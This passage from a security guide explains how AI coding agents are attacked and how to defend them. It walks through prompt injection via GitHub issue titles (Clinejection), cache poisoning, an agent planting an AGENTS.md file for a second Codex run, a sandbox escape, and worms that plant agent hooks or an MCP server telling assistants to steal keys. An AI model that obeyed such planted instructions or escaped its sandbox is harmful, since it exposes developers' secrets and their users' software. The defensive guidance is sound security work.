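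#### Separating notes from rules

OpenAI advises teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md or other checked-in documents and to treat memories only as an aid to recall. Gadgil and colleagues propose that less trusted files could supply facts but not override safety rules. For example, an agent could learn from a note that the tests need a database, but the note could not authorize it to skip approval to start one.

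The separation fails if the agent can promote its own notes, as GPT-5.2 did when it moved the installation instruction to AGENTS.md, so a person or a separate program has to approve each promotion. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) goes further and limits trusted memory to structured entries with little authority. It accepts that this makes memory less expressive. A fixed format can easily hold a test command or a folder name, but it can't as easily hold the reasons behind a design decision.

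#### Deletion when the agent finds something

In the credential test, GPT-5.5 usually removed the malicious instruction, which protects later sessions. But an agent with permission to delete rules can also delete a genuine one, by mistake or because planted text describes it as malicious. Opus was more cautious with the advertising rule. It identified the lines and asked the user whether to remove them. This works only if someone reads the question, which may not happen in an unattended session.

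Quarantine is a good compromise because the harness stops loading the suspicious file or note but keeps a copy until a person decides what to do with it. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Habler also recommends rapid quarantine, along with tracking origins and setting expiry dates. The agent may work less well during quarantine, particularly if the file contains most of the project's guidance.

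Users should also check that a deleted memory is gone. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, asking the agent to forget a cloud memory only downvotes it, and the user has to delete it permanently in GitHub's settings. A full clean-up also includes a separate search for code that the agent wrote while following the memory.

### A policy for the booking website

The four developers with the booking website could divide the controls like this:

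| | Instruction files | Saved notes |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change them | A developer, through a reviewed pull request | The agent, except in sessions that read issues, error reports or web pages |
| What they can contain | Rules, commands and package versions | Facts and preferences, but no permissions or commands to run |
| How long they last | Until someone changes them, with a review twice a year | 28 days, unless a developer decides to keep them |
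| What happens to suspicious text | The developers restore the last approved version | A developer moves the note out of the folder that loads |

The tools won't enforce all of this. Permission rules can protect the instruction files, but developers have to remember to turn memory off before the agent reads text from strangers. A short script can flag old notes and any that contain web addresses or commands. A developer should make the final decision about flagged notes, because a harmless note can also mention a command.

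The developers should test the policy over two sessions on a disposable machine. In the first, the agent reads a file containing a harmless false convention, such as an unusual name for new test files. The developers compare the instruction and memory files from before and after that session, delete the file containing the convention, and start a new session with an ordinary task. They record separately whether the agent saved the convention and whether it later followed the convention. If they normally switch between models, they should also try a strong model in the first session and a cheaper one in the second.

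## Running coding agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline is an automated service that tests, builds or publishes code when a repository changes. Many projects now run coding agents in their pipelines to sort new issues or review pull requests. A developer using an agent on a laptop can refuse a strange command or decline to trust a folder. In a pipeline, nobody is there to answer the agent's prompts, a stranger may be able to start it by opening an issue, and the machine may hold the keys for publishing the project's software.

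### What changes without a person present

The best-documented cases come from GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists the events that start a run and the jobs to carry out. Each job runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub gives the job a temporary token for acting on the repository, and the team can add its own secrets, such as a key for publishing packages. According to GitHub, attackers steal these secrets so they can publish malicious packages from their own machines and get into more projects.

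Anthropic and OpenAI offer ready-made workflow steps, called actions, for running their agents. These actions can let only people with write access to the repository start a run. But most bug reports on a public project come from people without write access, so a team that wants an agent to sort them has to lift this limit. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of Anthropic's action did not properly check who had started a run.

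Pull requests are riskier than issues because they contain files as well as text. GitHub (2026) warns about `pull_request_target`, an event that gives a workflow the main repository's token, secrets and build cache. If the workflow then downloads a stranger's branch, code in that branch can typically run with the same access. Since June 2026, version 7 of GitHub's checkout step has blocked common forms of this mistake.

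An agent in a build pipeline would wait indefinitely if it stopped to ask for approval, so teams usually approve its tools in advance. The vendor also has to decide what replaces the trust dialog. If the tool doesn't trust the project folder, workflows that depend on the project's settings stop working. If it trusts the folder automatically, a stranger's settings can take effect before anyone has seen them. Google's Gemini CLI trusted folders automatically in pipelines until April 2026.

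### The Gemini CLI flaw

Google disclosed the flaw in an advisory that OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.0, partly because the attacker needs no privileges and no action from a user. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists it as CVE-2026-12537.

The advisory covers two weaknesses, one of which involved folder trust. An attack on a workflow that reviews pull requests could have worked like this:

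1. A stranger opens a pull request that includes a `.gemini` folder with malicious environment variables.
2. The workflow downloads the proposed files and starts Gemini CLI among them.
3. Gemini CLI trusts the folder without asking and loads the variables.
4. The variables cause the stranger's code to run with the job's access.

The model doesn't have to follow an instruction at any point.

The other weakness did depend on the model. Gemini CLI has an auto-approval mode, which suits unattended runs. A team could list the shell commands it permitted, but in this mode Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list and allowed any command. Google recommends a strict list for workflows that sort issues filed by strangers, so a team could have followed that advice and still had no effective limit.

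Version 0.39.1 enforces the list and stops trusting folders automatically. Google's action runs the latest version by default, but a workflow that names an older version stays vulnerable until someone changes it.

Teams now have to set `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` to true for Gemini CLI to load a project's settings in a pipeline. The setting covers the files in every future pull request the workflow handles, so it is a broader decision than accepting a trust dialog. Google therefore tells teams to harden any workflow that receives untrusted input before they set the variable. A team that sets it just to fix a workflow the update broke, without hardening that workflow, restores much of the original risk.

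### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers have celebrated five million installs. On 21 December 2025 they added a workflow in which Claude analysed each new issue and responded to it. Any GitHub user could start the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands in it. The security researcher Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, showed how an issue title could lead to the theft of Cline's publishing keys:

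1. The attacker puts an instruction in the title of a new issue, and the workflow copies the title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude follows the instruction and installs a package, which runs the attacker's code on the runner.
3. The code poisons the repository's build cache, a store of files that later runs reuse to save time.
4. That night, the workflow that publishes Cline's test version restores the poisoned files, and the attacker's code runs again.
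5. This workflow holds publishing keys for npm and two extension marketplaces, and the code sends them to the attacker.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the issue workflow's token could read the repository and edit issues but could not change code. However, the workflow shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which gave an attacker a way around this limit. An attacker could not overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deleted old entries once the cache exceeded 10 GB. The attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk and then save new files under the names that the release workflow looked for.

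The nightly keys also gave the same access as the production keys. The extension marketplaces tie a key to the publisher, so the key for the test extension worked for the main one. On npm, Cline used the same package for nightly and production releases. Cline's production release process required a maintainer's approval, but a thief with these keys could bypass it by publishing from another computer.

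Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply after several attempts, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and started replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong npm key. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records that someone used the exposed key on 17 February to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release contained a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users had not asked for. Cline published a clean version and revoked the key about eight hours later. Its audit found no unauthorised releases of its editor extensions.

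The most obvious explanation is that the intruder started with an issue title, but the public evidence does not establish this. Khan tested the attack's opening steps on a copy of the repository, where Claude ran the planted code in every attempt. Khan also noticed failures in Cline's real nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that looked like cache poisoning, but couldn't tell how the intruder had got in. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* accordingly describes the workflow as "reportedly" exploited.

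GitHub has since closed the route through the cache. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a run on the default branch, the project's main version, can no longer write to that branch's cache if a stranger can start it. Runs started by pushes, schedules and several other events can still write to the cache. Gooding's *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (2026) describes `cache-mode`, which teams can set on individual workflows and jobs to restrict these runs too.

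The cache limit was one of several changes GitHub made to defaults between March and July 2026, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026). The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) describes another, which turns off installation scripts by default in npm version 12. This makes the package in step 2 less useful, but an attacker who can influence an agent with shell access doesn't need an installation script.

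### Similar flaws at three vendors

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented flaws in the pipeline versions of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Google also credits Meged as one of two people who reported the Gemini CLI flaw. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that Meged found them in the vendors' own repositories with default configurations, so careless users were not the main cause. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on the talk, describes these findings:

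| Tool | What Meged found | How the vendor responded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Gaps in the rules for commands, file reading and web requests could expose secrets | Anthropic issued three patches over about three months |
| Gemini CLI | Secrets that the harness hid from the agent were still available elsewhere on the runner | Google redesigned how the tool handles trust |
| Codex | An agent could leave instructions for the next agent | OpenAI separated the two agents' jobs |

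The Codex flaw was in a workflow that looked for duplicate issues. A first Codex run read and classified a stranger's issue, ordinary code checked the classification, and a second Codex run applied it with a GitHub token. OpenAI had intended the first run to have no tools, but Meged got it to write an AGENTS.md file in the folder that both runs used. The classification looked normal and passed the check. When the second run started, Codex loaded the new AGENTS.md as instructions, so it had both the attacker's instructions and the token.

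The check examined only the classification, but the first run could also influence the second through the shared folder. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs. According to the attendee's notes, each job now has its own copy of the repository, the sandbox is read-only, and AGENTS.md is protected.

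SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. An attacker could not necessarily have taken over all of them, because the damage depends on each workflow's token and tools. An earlier study by Aikido Security, which, like Novee, sells security products, also found the general pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies. Daelman, who wrote up that study, says Google fixed its own Gemini CLI repository within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido's description of the pattern was already public while Cline's workflow was still exposed.

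#### A disputed attack on Codex releases

*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes an attack on a different OpenAI workflow, which labelled new issues. Worty and Madder, who work for the supply chain security vendor Depi, say a flaw in the workflow let them gain control over the pipeline that publishes Codex's npm package.

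There is no confirmed compromise of the official package. *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Depi escaped the sandbox and extracted tokens in its own test environment, but did not confirm that it could publish a malicious version. Depi's test let Codex write to the project folder, while OpenAI's public configuration was read-only. GitHub's new cache limits could have blocked another step of the attack.

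OpenAI still replaced the agent with a direct call to a model that has no tools for running commands. This is a better fix than another command filter, because choosing a label doesn't require a shell.

### How an attack persists after the run

A runner may exist for only a few minutes, so an attacker who wants to keep any influence has to change something that outlasts it or steal something that works elsewhere.

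| What persists | How it helps the attacker later | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned cache | A later job restores the files, possibly with more access | Jobs that read strangers' text cannot write to the cache, and release jobs do not use it |
| Committed file | Later runs and developers load the changed code, settings or instructions | The agent cannot push code, and a person reviews every merge |
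| Workflow file | The pipeline runs the attacker's job whenever a chosen event occurs | Only named people can change workflows or start them |
| Reused runner | The next job encounters programs or files left on the machine | Every job gets a new machine |
| Stolen token | The attacker can use it from another computer until it expires or someone revokes it | Tokens have few permissions and expire quickly |

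Running each job on a new machine solves only one of these problems. Cline's issue workflow ran on a temporary machine that could not push code, but an attacker could still reach the release workflow through the shared cache. Teams that host their own runners often reuse them, so they need to check that each machine is reset between jobs. Teams can also limit who can start workflows with an allowlist that GitHub now offers for organisations and individual repositories.

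GitHub's job token normally expires when the job ends, but a publishing key can work for months. Cline's exposed npm key still worked eight days after the company tried to replace it. Cline's GitHub workflow now gets a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no permanent npm key to steal.

This makes the release workflow more important to protect. Malicious code running inside an approved workflow may be able to request the same credential, and the last stage of Depi's proposed attack relied on this. Each new Cline release also includes a signed record of the commit and workflow run that produced it. A release published from an attacker's own computer would lack this record, but one that the real workflow built from a poisoned cache could have a valid record.

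### A safer way to sort issues

Suppose the four developers with the booking website want an agent to sort new issues. It needs to choose a label, estimate urgency and identify possible duplicates. They can divide the work into two jobs:

1. A new issue starts the reading job on a new machine. The job's token can only read the repository, and the job has no access to the build cache.
2. The agent reads the issue and can search the project's files. It has no shell and cannot edit files. Its settings and instruction files come from the reviewed main branch.
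3. The team gives this job no secrets. A proxy on another machine adds the key for the model's provider to each request and enforces a daily spending limit. A firewall outside the agent's control allows only the proxy and the GitHub services that the runner needs.
4. The agent returns a label from a fixed list, an urgency from one to three, and either the number of a possible duplicate or zero.
5. The second job starts on another new machine and runs a short program with no language model. It takes the new issue's number from GitHub's event record, not from the agent. It rejects unknown labels, extra fields and numbers that don't match an existing issue.
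6. If the result is valid, the program applies the label and links the possible duplicate. Its token can edit issues but not code. A person decides whether to close anything.

The second job receives only those three values. It does not load files from the first job or insert the agent's answer into a shell command, since doing either could create another form of the Codex problem.

| Measure | What it blocks | What remains possible |
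|---|---|---|
| Read-only token | Changes to code, workflows and issues by the reading job | Reading anything in the repository |
| No team secrets on the machine | Theft of publishing keys and the model key | Using up the daily model budget |
| No shell or file editing | Planted commands and new instruction files | A flaw in the harness that lets code run anyway |
| No cache access | An attack on the release job through the cache | Poisoning by another workflow that can write to the cache |
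| Separate job with checked values | Free text or files reaching a job that can make changes | A wrong label, urgency or duplicate |
| New machine for each job | Leftover files and programs affecting a later run | Changes stored elsewhere, such as in the cache |
| Restricted network | Direct contact with an attacker's server | Sending data through an allowed service |

The rule about secrets must cover the whole machine. Meged's work on Gemini CLI and Depi's test both found secrets in other processes on the runner, even though the harness had kept them out of the agent's environment. GitHub's token is still on the machine, so its permissions matter even if the agent never receives it directly.

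The proxy takes some work to set up. A team that doesn't want to maintain one can copy OpenAI's simpler design, in which ordinary code sends the issue to a model and receives a label. This design puts the key on the runner, but the model has no tool that could read it. The model also can't search the project's files, so it may be worse at identifying which part of the website has the bug.

#### Protecting the release job separately

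The developers should also assume that another workflow may be less secure. Khan recommends keeping caches out of release jobs, which adds a few minutes to each build, and publishing test versions under a different name with different keys. Someone who steals a test key then can't use it to publish the version that most people use.

An agent that reviews pull requests needs similar limits, and it should never load settings or instructions from the branch under review. If the team wants the agent to write fixes, the reading job can produce a patch (a file listing proposed changes) and a separate job can turn it into a pull request. The second job should refuse changes to workflows, settings and instruction files. A developer still has to review the code, because a program can't reliably tell a bug fix from a harmful change.

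#### Testing the design

Developers can test the agent by opening an issue that contains a harmless planted instruction in a copy of the repository with fake keys. They should also test what would happen if an attacker took full control of the agent. To do this, they can add a temporary script to the reading job that tries to edit an issue, save a cache entry and contact an unlisted server. All three attempts should fail.

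The second job needs its own test, run without the model. The developers give the job an invented label, a paragraph in the urgency field and the number of an issue that doesn't exist, and check that it rejects each one. They also add a field naming a different issue to change, which the job should reject too.

If these tests pass, an attacker who fully controls the agent's answer can use it only to mislabel the issue they opened. They can still exhaust the model budget by opening hundreds of issues, so the team needs a way to sort issues by hand. The planted text also stays in the issue after sorting. If a developer later asks an agent on a laptop to fix the reported bug, that agent will read the same text, possibly with access to a shell and the developer's keys.

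## Finding and removing what an attacker left behind

Uninstalling a malicious package does not undo the changes its code made. In 2026, several worms (programs that copy themselves from one victim to the next) arrived in npm packages and added hooks and editor tasks to restart themselves. A team cleaning up after such an attack has to find all of these changes, and some obvious first steps can make the damage worse.

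### How Mini Shai-Hulud spread

The Mini Shai-Hulud worm appeared on 29 April 2026 in four npm packages used with SAP's business software. The packages' installation scripts started it, so it did not need a prompt injection. It collected keys from the machine and used any npm key it found to publish infected versions of the victim's packages. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud Weaponizes Tasks.JSON Files*, the first wave reached more than 1,000 repositories.

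The worm also used stolen GitHub credentials to write to up to fifty branches of each of the victim's repositories. It added a Claude Code hook that ran at the start of a session and a VS Code task that ran when someone opened the folder. Either could restart the worm after the developer had removed the package. A colleague who had never installed the package could also run the worm by opening the project. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* adds that the worm searched the victim's computer for other Claude Code and VS Code projects and put the same hooks in them.

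The best-known wave hit TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites, on 11 May. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) records 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, published between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The attackers used a stranger's pull request to poison the build cache, much as in the Cline case, and then took a publishing credential from the runner's memory. The malicious versions therefore came from TanStack's real release workflow. An outside researcher noticed within 26 minutes, and the maintainers marked the versions as unsafe within the hour, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. Another wave on 19 May compromised 639 versions of 323 packages, by Hive Security's count.

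### Was it the first attack of its kind?

Much of the worm's method had been used before, although Sonar calls the hijacking of coding agents its "novel contribution". *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* (Xhaflaire, 2026) describes projects that attackers presented as job assignments. When a developer opened one in VS Code and trusted it, an editor task ran the attackers' code. Jamf, the security company where Xhaflaire works, saw these tasks in December 2025 and January 2026, and Microsoft (2026) described similar projects in February. OpenSourceMalware traces Mini Shai-Hulud's editor task to this campaign, which researchers have linked to North Korea and found in more than 1,900 public repositories.

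An earlier worm, SANDWORM_MODE, also changed coding agents' settings. It spread in February 2026 through 19 npm packages, some with names that resembled popular ones (Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*). It installed a malicious MCP server and registered it with the AI tools it found on the machine, including Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, according to SC Media. The server gave the assistant instructions to read the developer's keys and pass them on.

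The novelty claim is more convincing if limited to worms that spread a Claude Code session-start hook through repositories. OpenSourceMalware disputes that the editor task is "novel" but lists the hook as something Mini Shai-Hulud added. The history is useful to defenders because a search written for the North Korean campaign would also have found this worm, if it looked for any unfamiliar task that runs when a folder is opened.

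### Miasma and later campaigns

Miasma, a descendant of Mini Shai-Hulud, appeared at the end of May. SecuriTricks' *Preinstall to persistence* (2026) says Microsoft found it in more than 90 versions of 32 Red Hat packages. Red Hat's own pipeline had published them, so they carried valid signatures. On 3 June a further wave hit 57 packages. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* also reports 123 repositories with planted settings for both Claude Code and Gemini. The commits SafeDep examined in one maintainer's projects were labelled as routine dependency updates.

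Two days later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. Kurmi, in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, traces this to one malicious commit in one repository, made with a contributor's stolen account. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, writes that the worm "reached" all 73, but GitHub may well have disabled more repositories than were infected. Fogel's article covers a variant called Hades, which wrote settings or rules for Claude Code, Gemini, VS Code and Cursor into every repository the victim could change. According to Dataminr, on 9 June somebody published what they claimed was the whole Miasma toolkit, with attacks on 15 coding agents. Variants that appeared after that may not have come from the original group.

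In early August another Shai-Hulud variant compromised more than 440 packages. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) found that five repositories were still distributing infected settings for Claude Code and VS Code five days later. In October a smaller worm, testmetest, took over 42 repositories belonging to 11 owners and used the same kinds of files (dasTECHNO, *npm-Wurm testmetest*, 2026).

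Attackers have used similar methods without a worm. On 29 October, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a tampered Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that Cursor's notice covers versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 on Windows and macOS, and that Anthropic's channels were unaffected. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes a copy from a different marketplace, Open VSX, so a team should check the installed version wherever it came from. The extension added the attacker's SSH key, which allows remote logins, and opened a connection the attacker could use to get back in.

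In November Google reported that a group it links to North Korea had attacked cryptocurrency companies. After getting in through fake recruiters, the attackers changed Claude Code's settings in the companies' internal repositories so that starting the agent downloaded a backdoor. They also named their GitHub tokens after Microsoft Copilot to make them look ordinary (Cornelißen (2026), in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration*). Private repositories and tokens with familiar names therefore need checking too.

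### Cleaning up in the right order

Suppose one of the four developers with the booking website discovers that they installed a compromised package this morning. They would have to wait a little before deleting the package and revoking every key, though the natural reaction is to do both immediately.

#### Isolate the machine

Mini Shai-Hulud could install a background service that kept checking whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If GitHub rejected the token, the service deleted the user's home folder. A developer who revoked the token before removing the service could lose their work and much of the evidence. OSV's advisory recommends replacing credentials immediately but doesn't warn about this service. Microsoft found a similar component in a later variant that affected more than 400 packages, probably the August wave.

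Disconnecting the machine prevents the deletion because the service can no longer receive a rejection from GitHub. The developer should turn off every network connection. A company filter that answers blocked requests with an error page might not be enough, since the service could mistake the error for a rejection.

Disconnecting is the wrong move against some other malware. According to CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026), SANDWORM_MODE destroyed the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out data. An offline machine could meet both conditions. If the team doesn't know which malware it has, pausing a virtual machine or switching off a laptop is safer than leaving it running offline, although switching off loses whatever was in memory. The team should copy the laptop's disk before starting it normally again, because the malware may start with it.

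The team also has to find out who else is affected. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes how the software company Infinum scanned all its computers through its device-management system instead of relying on engineers to check their own. Infinum planned to isolate any infected machine, copy the disk and confirm that nothing could trigger the deletion before replacing secrets. The scan found no infected machines, so Infinum did not need the rest of the plan.

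#### Preserve the evidence

The developers start the laptop from a separate drive, or connect its disk to another computer, and make a full copy of the disk. They also export the logs from GitHub, the package registry and their cloud provider, because the logs may expire. The disk alone may not show what happened. SANDWORM_MODE deleted its main program from disk as soon as it had loaded, and Mini Shai-Hulud deleted the program it had downloaded to run its own code.

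A machine may be compromised even if the malicious package's folder is missing. In the TanStack attack, part of the malicious code arrived as an optional dependency designed to fail during installation, so npm discarded it and left no folder. Developers should check lockfiles and installation logs for the affected version numbers.

Investigators should not ask a coding agent on the infected laptop to investigate. Starting the agent could run a planted hook, and its instruction files may be part of the attack. It is safer to read the laptop's files in a plain text viewer on a clean machine.

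#### Check each place where the attack could persist

The table lists the main places to inspect.

| Place | What to inspect | What attackers or researchers have put there |
|---|---|---|
| Shell startup files | `.zshrc`, `.bashrc`, `.profile` and PowerShell profiles | A line that kept Claude Code's memory switched on, in Cisco's demonstration |
| Scheduled jobs and services | Cron jobs, systemd services, macOS LaunchAgents and Windows scheduled tasks | Mini Shai-Hulud's token checker, and a second service that fetched commands through GitHub |
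| SSH keys | `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`, SSH settings and keys registered with GitHub | The key added by the tampered Claude Code extension |
| User and project hooks | `settings.json` and `settings.local.json` in each `.claude` folder, and the equivalents for other agents | Session-start hooks that restarted Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma |
| Git hooks | `.git/hooks` in each project, and the template folder named in Git's settings | SANDWORM_MODE's hooks, which Git copied into every new project |
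| Editor tasks and extensions | `.vscode/tasks.json`, personal tasks and the list of installed extensions | Tasks that ran when the folder opened |
| MCP settings | `.mcp.json`, `~/.claude.json`, `~/.cursor/mcp.json` and the programs they start | SANDWORM_MODE's server, in a hidden folder with a harmless-sounding name |
| Instruction and memory files | CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, `.cursor/rules` and the agents' memory folders | Rules for Cursor, written by Hades |
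| Workflow files | `.github/workflows` on every branch | A false formatting check, on a branch whose name imitated GitHub's update bot |
| Package settings | Installation scripts and settings for npm, Composer and Bundler | Commands that started Miasma |

The last row comes from SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, which found Miasma's loader in seven kinds of configuration file. If an entry starts a script, the developers have to find and remove the script as well. They should also ask which coding agents each person uses. When the security company Deepwatch investigated one attack, it found AI tools that the organisation did not manage, and settings for such tools are easy to miss.

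A search for filenames from a published report finds only the variant in that report. Mini Shai-Hulud's main program was called `execution.js` in the SAP packages and `router_init.js` in the TanStack packages. Developers should therefore look for any hook, task or service that nobody on the team can explain.

#### Rebuild if in doubt

If the malicious settings reached a repository but nobody opened it in a tool that would run them, the team can delete the settings without reinstalling its machines. But the installation script ran on the booking developer's laptop with the developer's permissions. The team might miss some of the changes it made, so reinstalling the operating system on that laptop is the better choice.

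The developer should then download the code from a reviewed commit and copy back only the personal files they need. Restoring the whole home folder could bring back the hook or the startup command, and so could a service that syncs editor settings between computers. Microsoft also recommends clearing package caches and rebuilding any shared machine images, so that future build jobs do not start from an infected copy.

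#### Replace credentials from a clean machine

Once the laptop is offline and the team has copied its disk, another developer can start replacing credentials while the inspection continues. Waiting until the laptop is rebuilt would give the attacker more time to use the old credentials.

Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) shows how much damage an attacker can do with one stolen credential that is not replaced. The worm ran on the company's build machines at 19:21 on 11 May, about a minute after the first malicious TanStack release. Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it believed the worm had taken but missed one. Sixty hours later an attacker used that credential to make a malicious commit, then copied all the company's repositories and demanded a ransom. After confirming the compromise on 16 May, the company needed about 30 hours to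 suspend or replace the remaining credentials. It did not pay the ransom, and neither its own investigation nor an outside one found changes to the code its customers receive.

The list should therefore include every credential the infected machine could reach, even without evidence of theft. For the booking website, that means npm and GitHub tokens, cloud keys, SSH keys, the contents of `.env` files, and the keys for Claude or other AI services. The security company Socket advises replacing npm tokens first, then GitHub access, AWS, Vault and Kubernetes credentials, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. This order makes sense for a worm that spreads through npm, but a team whose cloud key can read customer data may reasonably replace that key first.

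Attackers can also use a stolen credential to create another one that still works after the team revokes the first. The developers have to review the tokens, SSH keys and connected applications on each account and remove any they did not create. They should also look for npm releases that nobody on the team made and for unfamiliar public repositories under their own accounts, because the worm stored stolen data in such repositories.

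#### Search every branch and every copy

Since the worm could write to fifty branches, a clean main branch does not mean a clean repository. An old feature branch could start the infection again months later. On a clean machine, a developer can download the repository with `git clone --mirror`, which fetches all the branches but creates no project folder for an editor or agent to open. This command then lists every commit that touched the usual settings folders:

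`git log --all --full-history -- .claude .gemini .cursor .vscode .github`

The developers should add CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and any other file names their tools use. After deleting the planted files, they have to check that the files are gone from the latest version of every branch. Older commits will still contain them, so restoring an old version can also restore the hook. Deepwatch found agent and editor settings in a Git restore during its investigation.

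The other three developers may already have downloaded an infected branch. They should not open the project until they have checked or replaced their copies, and anyone who has already opened it in an affected tool may need the full procedure. The team should also warn people who maintain public forks, since it can't clean those itself. OX Security found five repositories still distributing infected settings, which shows how easily a copy can outlast the main clean-up.

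### Detecting the next attack

#### What to log

A log of agent commands should record the time, the folder, the full command and the session it came from. The team should store it on another machine, where the malware can't reach it. This log would miss a planted hook, because the hook runs without a tool call. An operating-system log of new processes can show what the hook ran, and is more useful if it records which program started each process.

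The team also needs alerts for writes to the places listed in the inspection table. An alert is much more useful if it identifies the process that made the change, because an editor may legitimately save `.vscode/tasks.json`, while an npm installation script rarely needs to edit Claude Code's personal settings. *Mini Shai-Hulud Claude Code or VS Code Persistence Hook Injection Analytic* (Beardslee, 2026) gives a detection rule based on this distinction. Rules that look only for Node.js, the program that normally runs npm's scripts, would have missed much of Mini Shai-Hulud, which ran on a less common alternative called Bun.

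Knowing which process wrote the settings file helps less on a colleague's computer. If the colleague downloads a branch with a planted hook, Git writes the file, just as it does for every legitimate settings change, so the team has to compare the file with the last approved version.

#### Where normal work causes false alarms

CrowdStrike, which sells monitoring software, studied 14 of SANDWORM_MODE's behaviours. Only nine produced a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough to show customers as alerts. The rules for those two looked for a Node.js process acting on a path or command with few legitimate uses. CrowdStrike has a commercial reason to present its detection as effective, so this result is fairly strong evidence that monitoring will miss some malicious behaviour.

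The trouble is that coding agents and build pipelines do most of the same things as the worm:

| Suspicious event | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's settings change during a session | The user chose not to see a permission prompt again |
| A new MCP server appears | A developer installed a plugin |
| Many project settings change at once | Git switched to another branch |
| A process publishes a package or pushes commits | The release pipeline is working normally |
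| A process deletes many files | A build script is removing old output |
| A process searches for AI tools and their keys | A development tool is checking its connections |

The team can reduce these alarms by recording normal activity for a week or two before turning alerts on. It could then alert developers only to rare events, such as an installation script that writes to a startup file, and save the rest for investigations. CrowdStrike does something similar with signals that are too noisy to show customers.

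Those quieter records need to last long enough to be useful. On developers' machines, SANDWORM_MODE waited 48 to 96 hours before starting its main attack, and by then a short-lived log might no longer show the installation. Microsoft's published hunting queries for the later Shai-Hulud variant search only the previous three days, so a team that starts investigating a week later has to extend them.

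The four developers can test their alerts by installing their own test package on a disposable machine. Its installation script adds an entry to Claude Code's settings, a VS Code task and a scheduled job, each of which only creates an empty file. The alerts should identify the script as the source of all three changes. One developer can then hide a similar hook on an old branch of a test repository and ask the others to find it without opening the project in an editor or agent.
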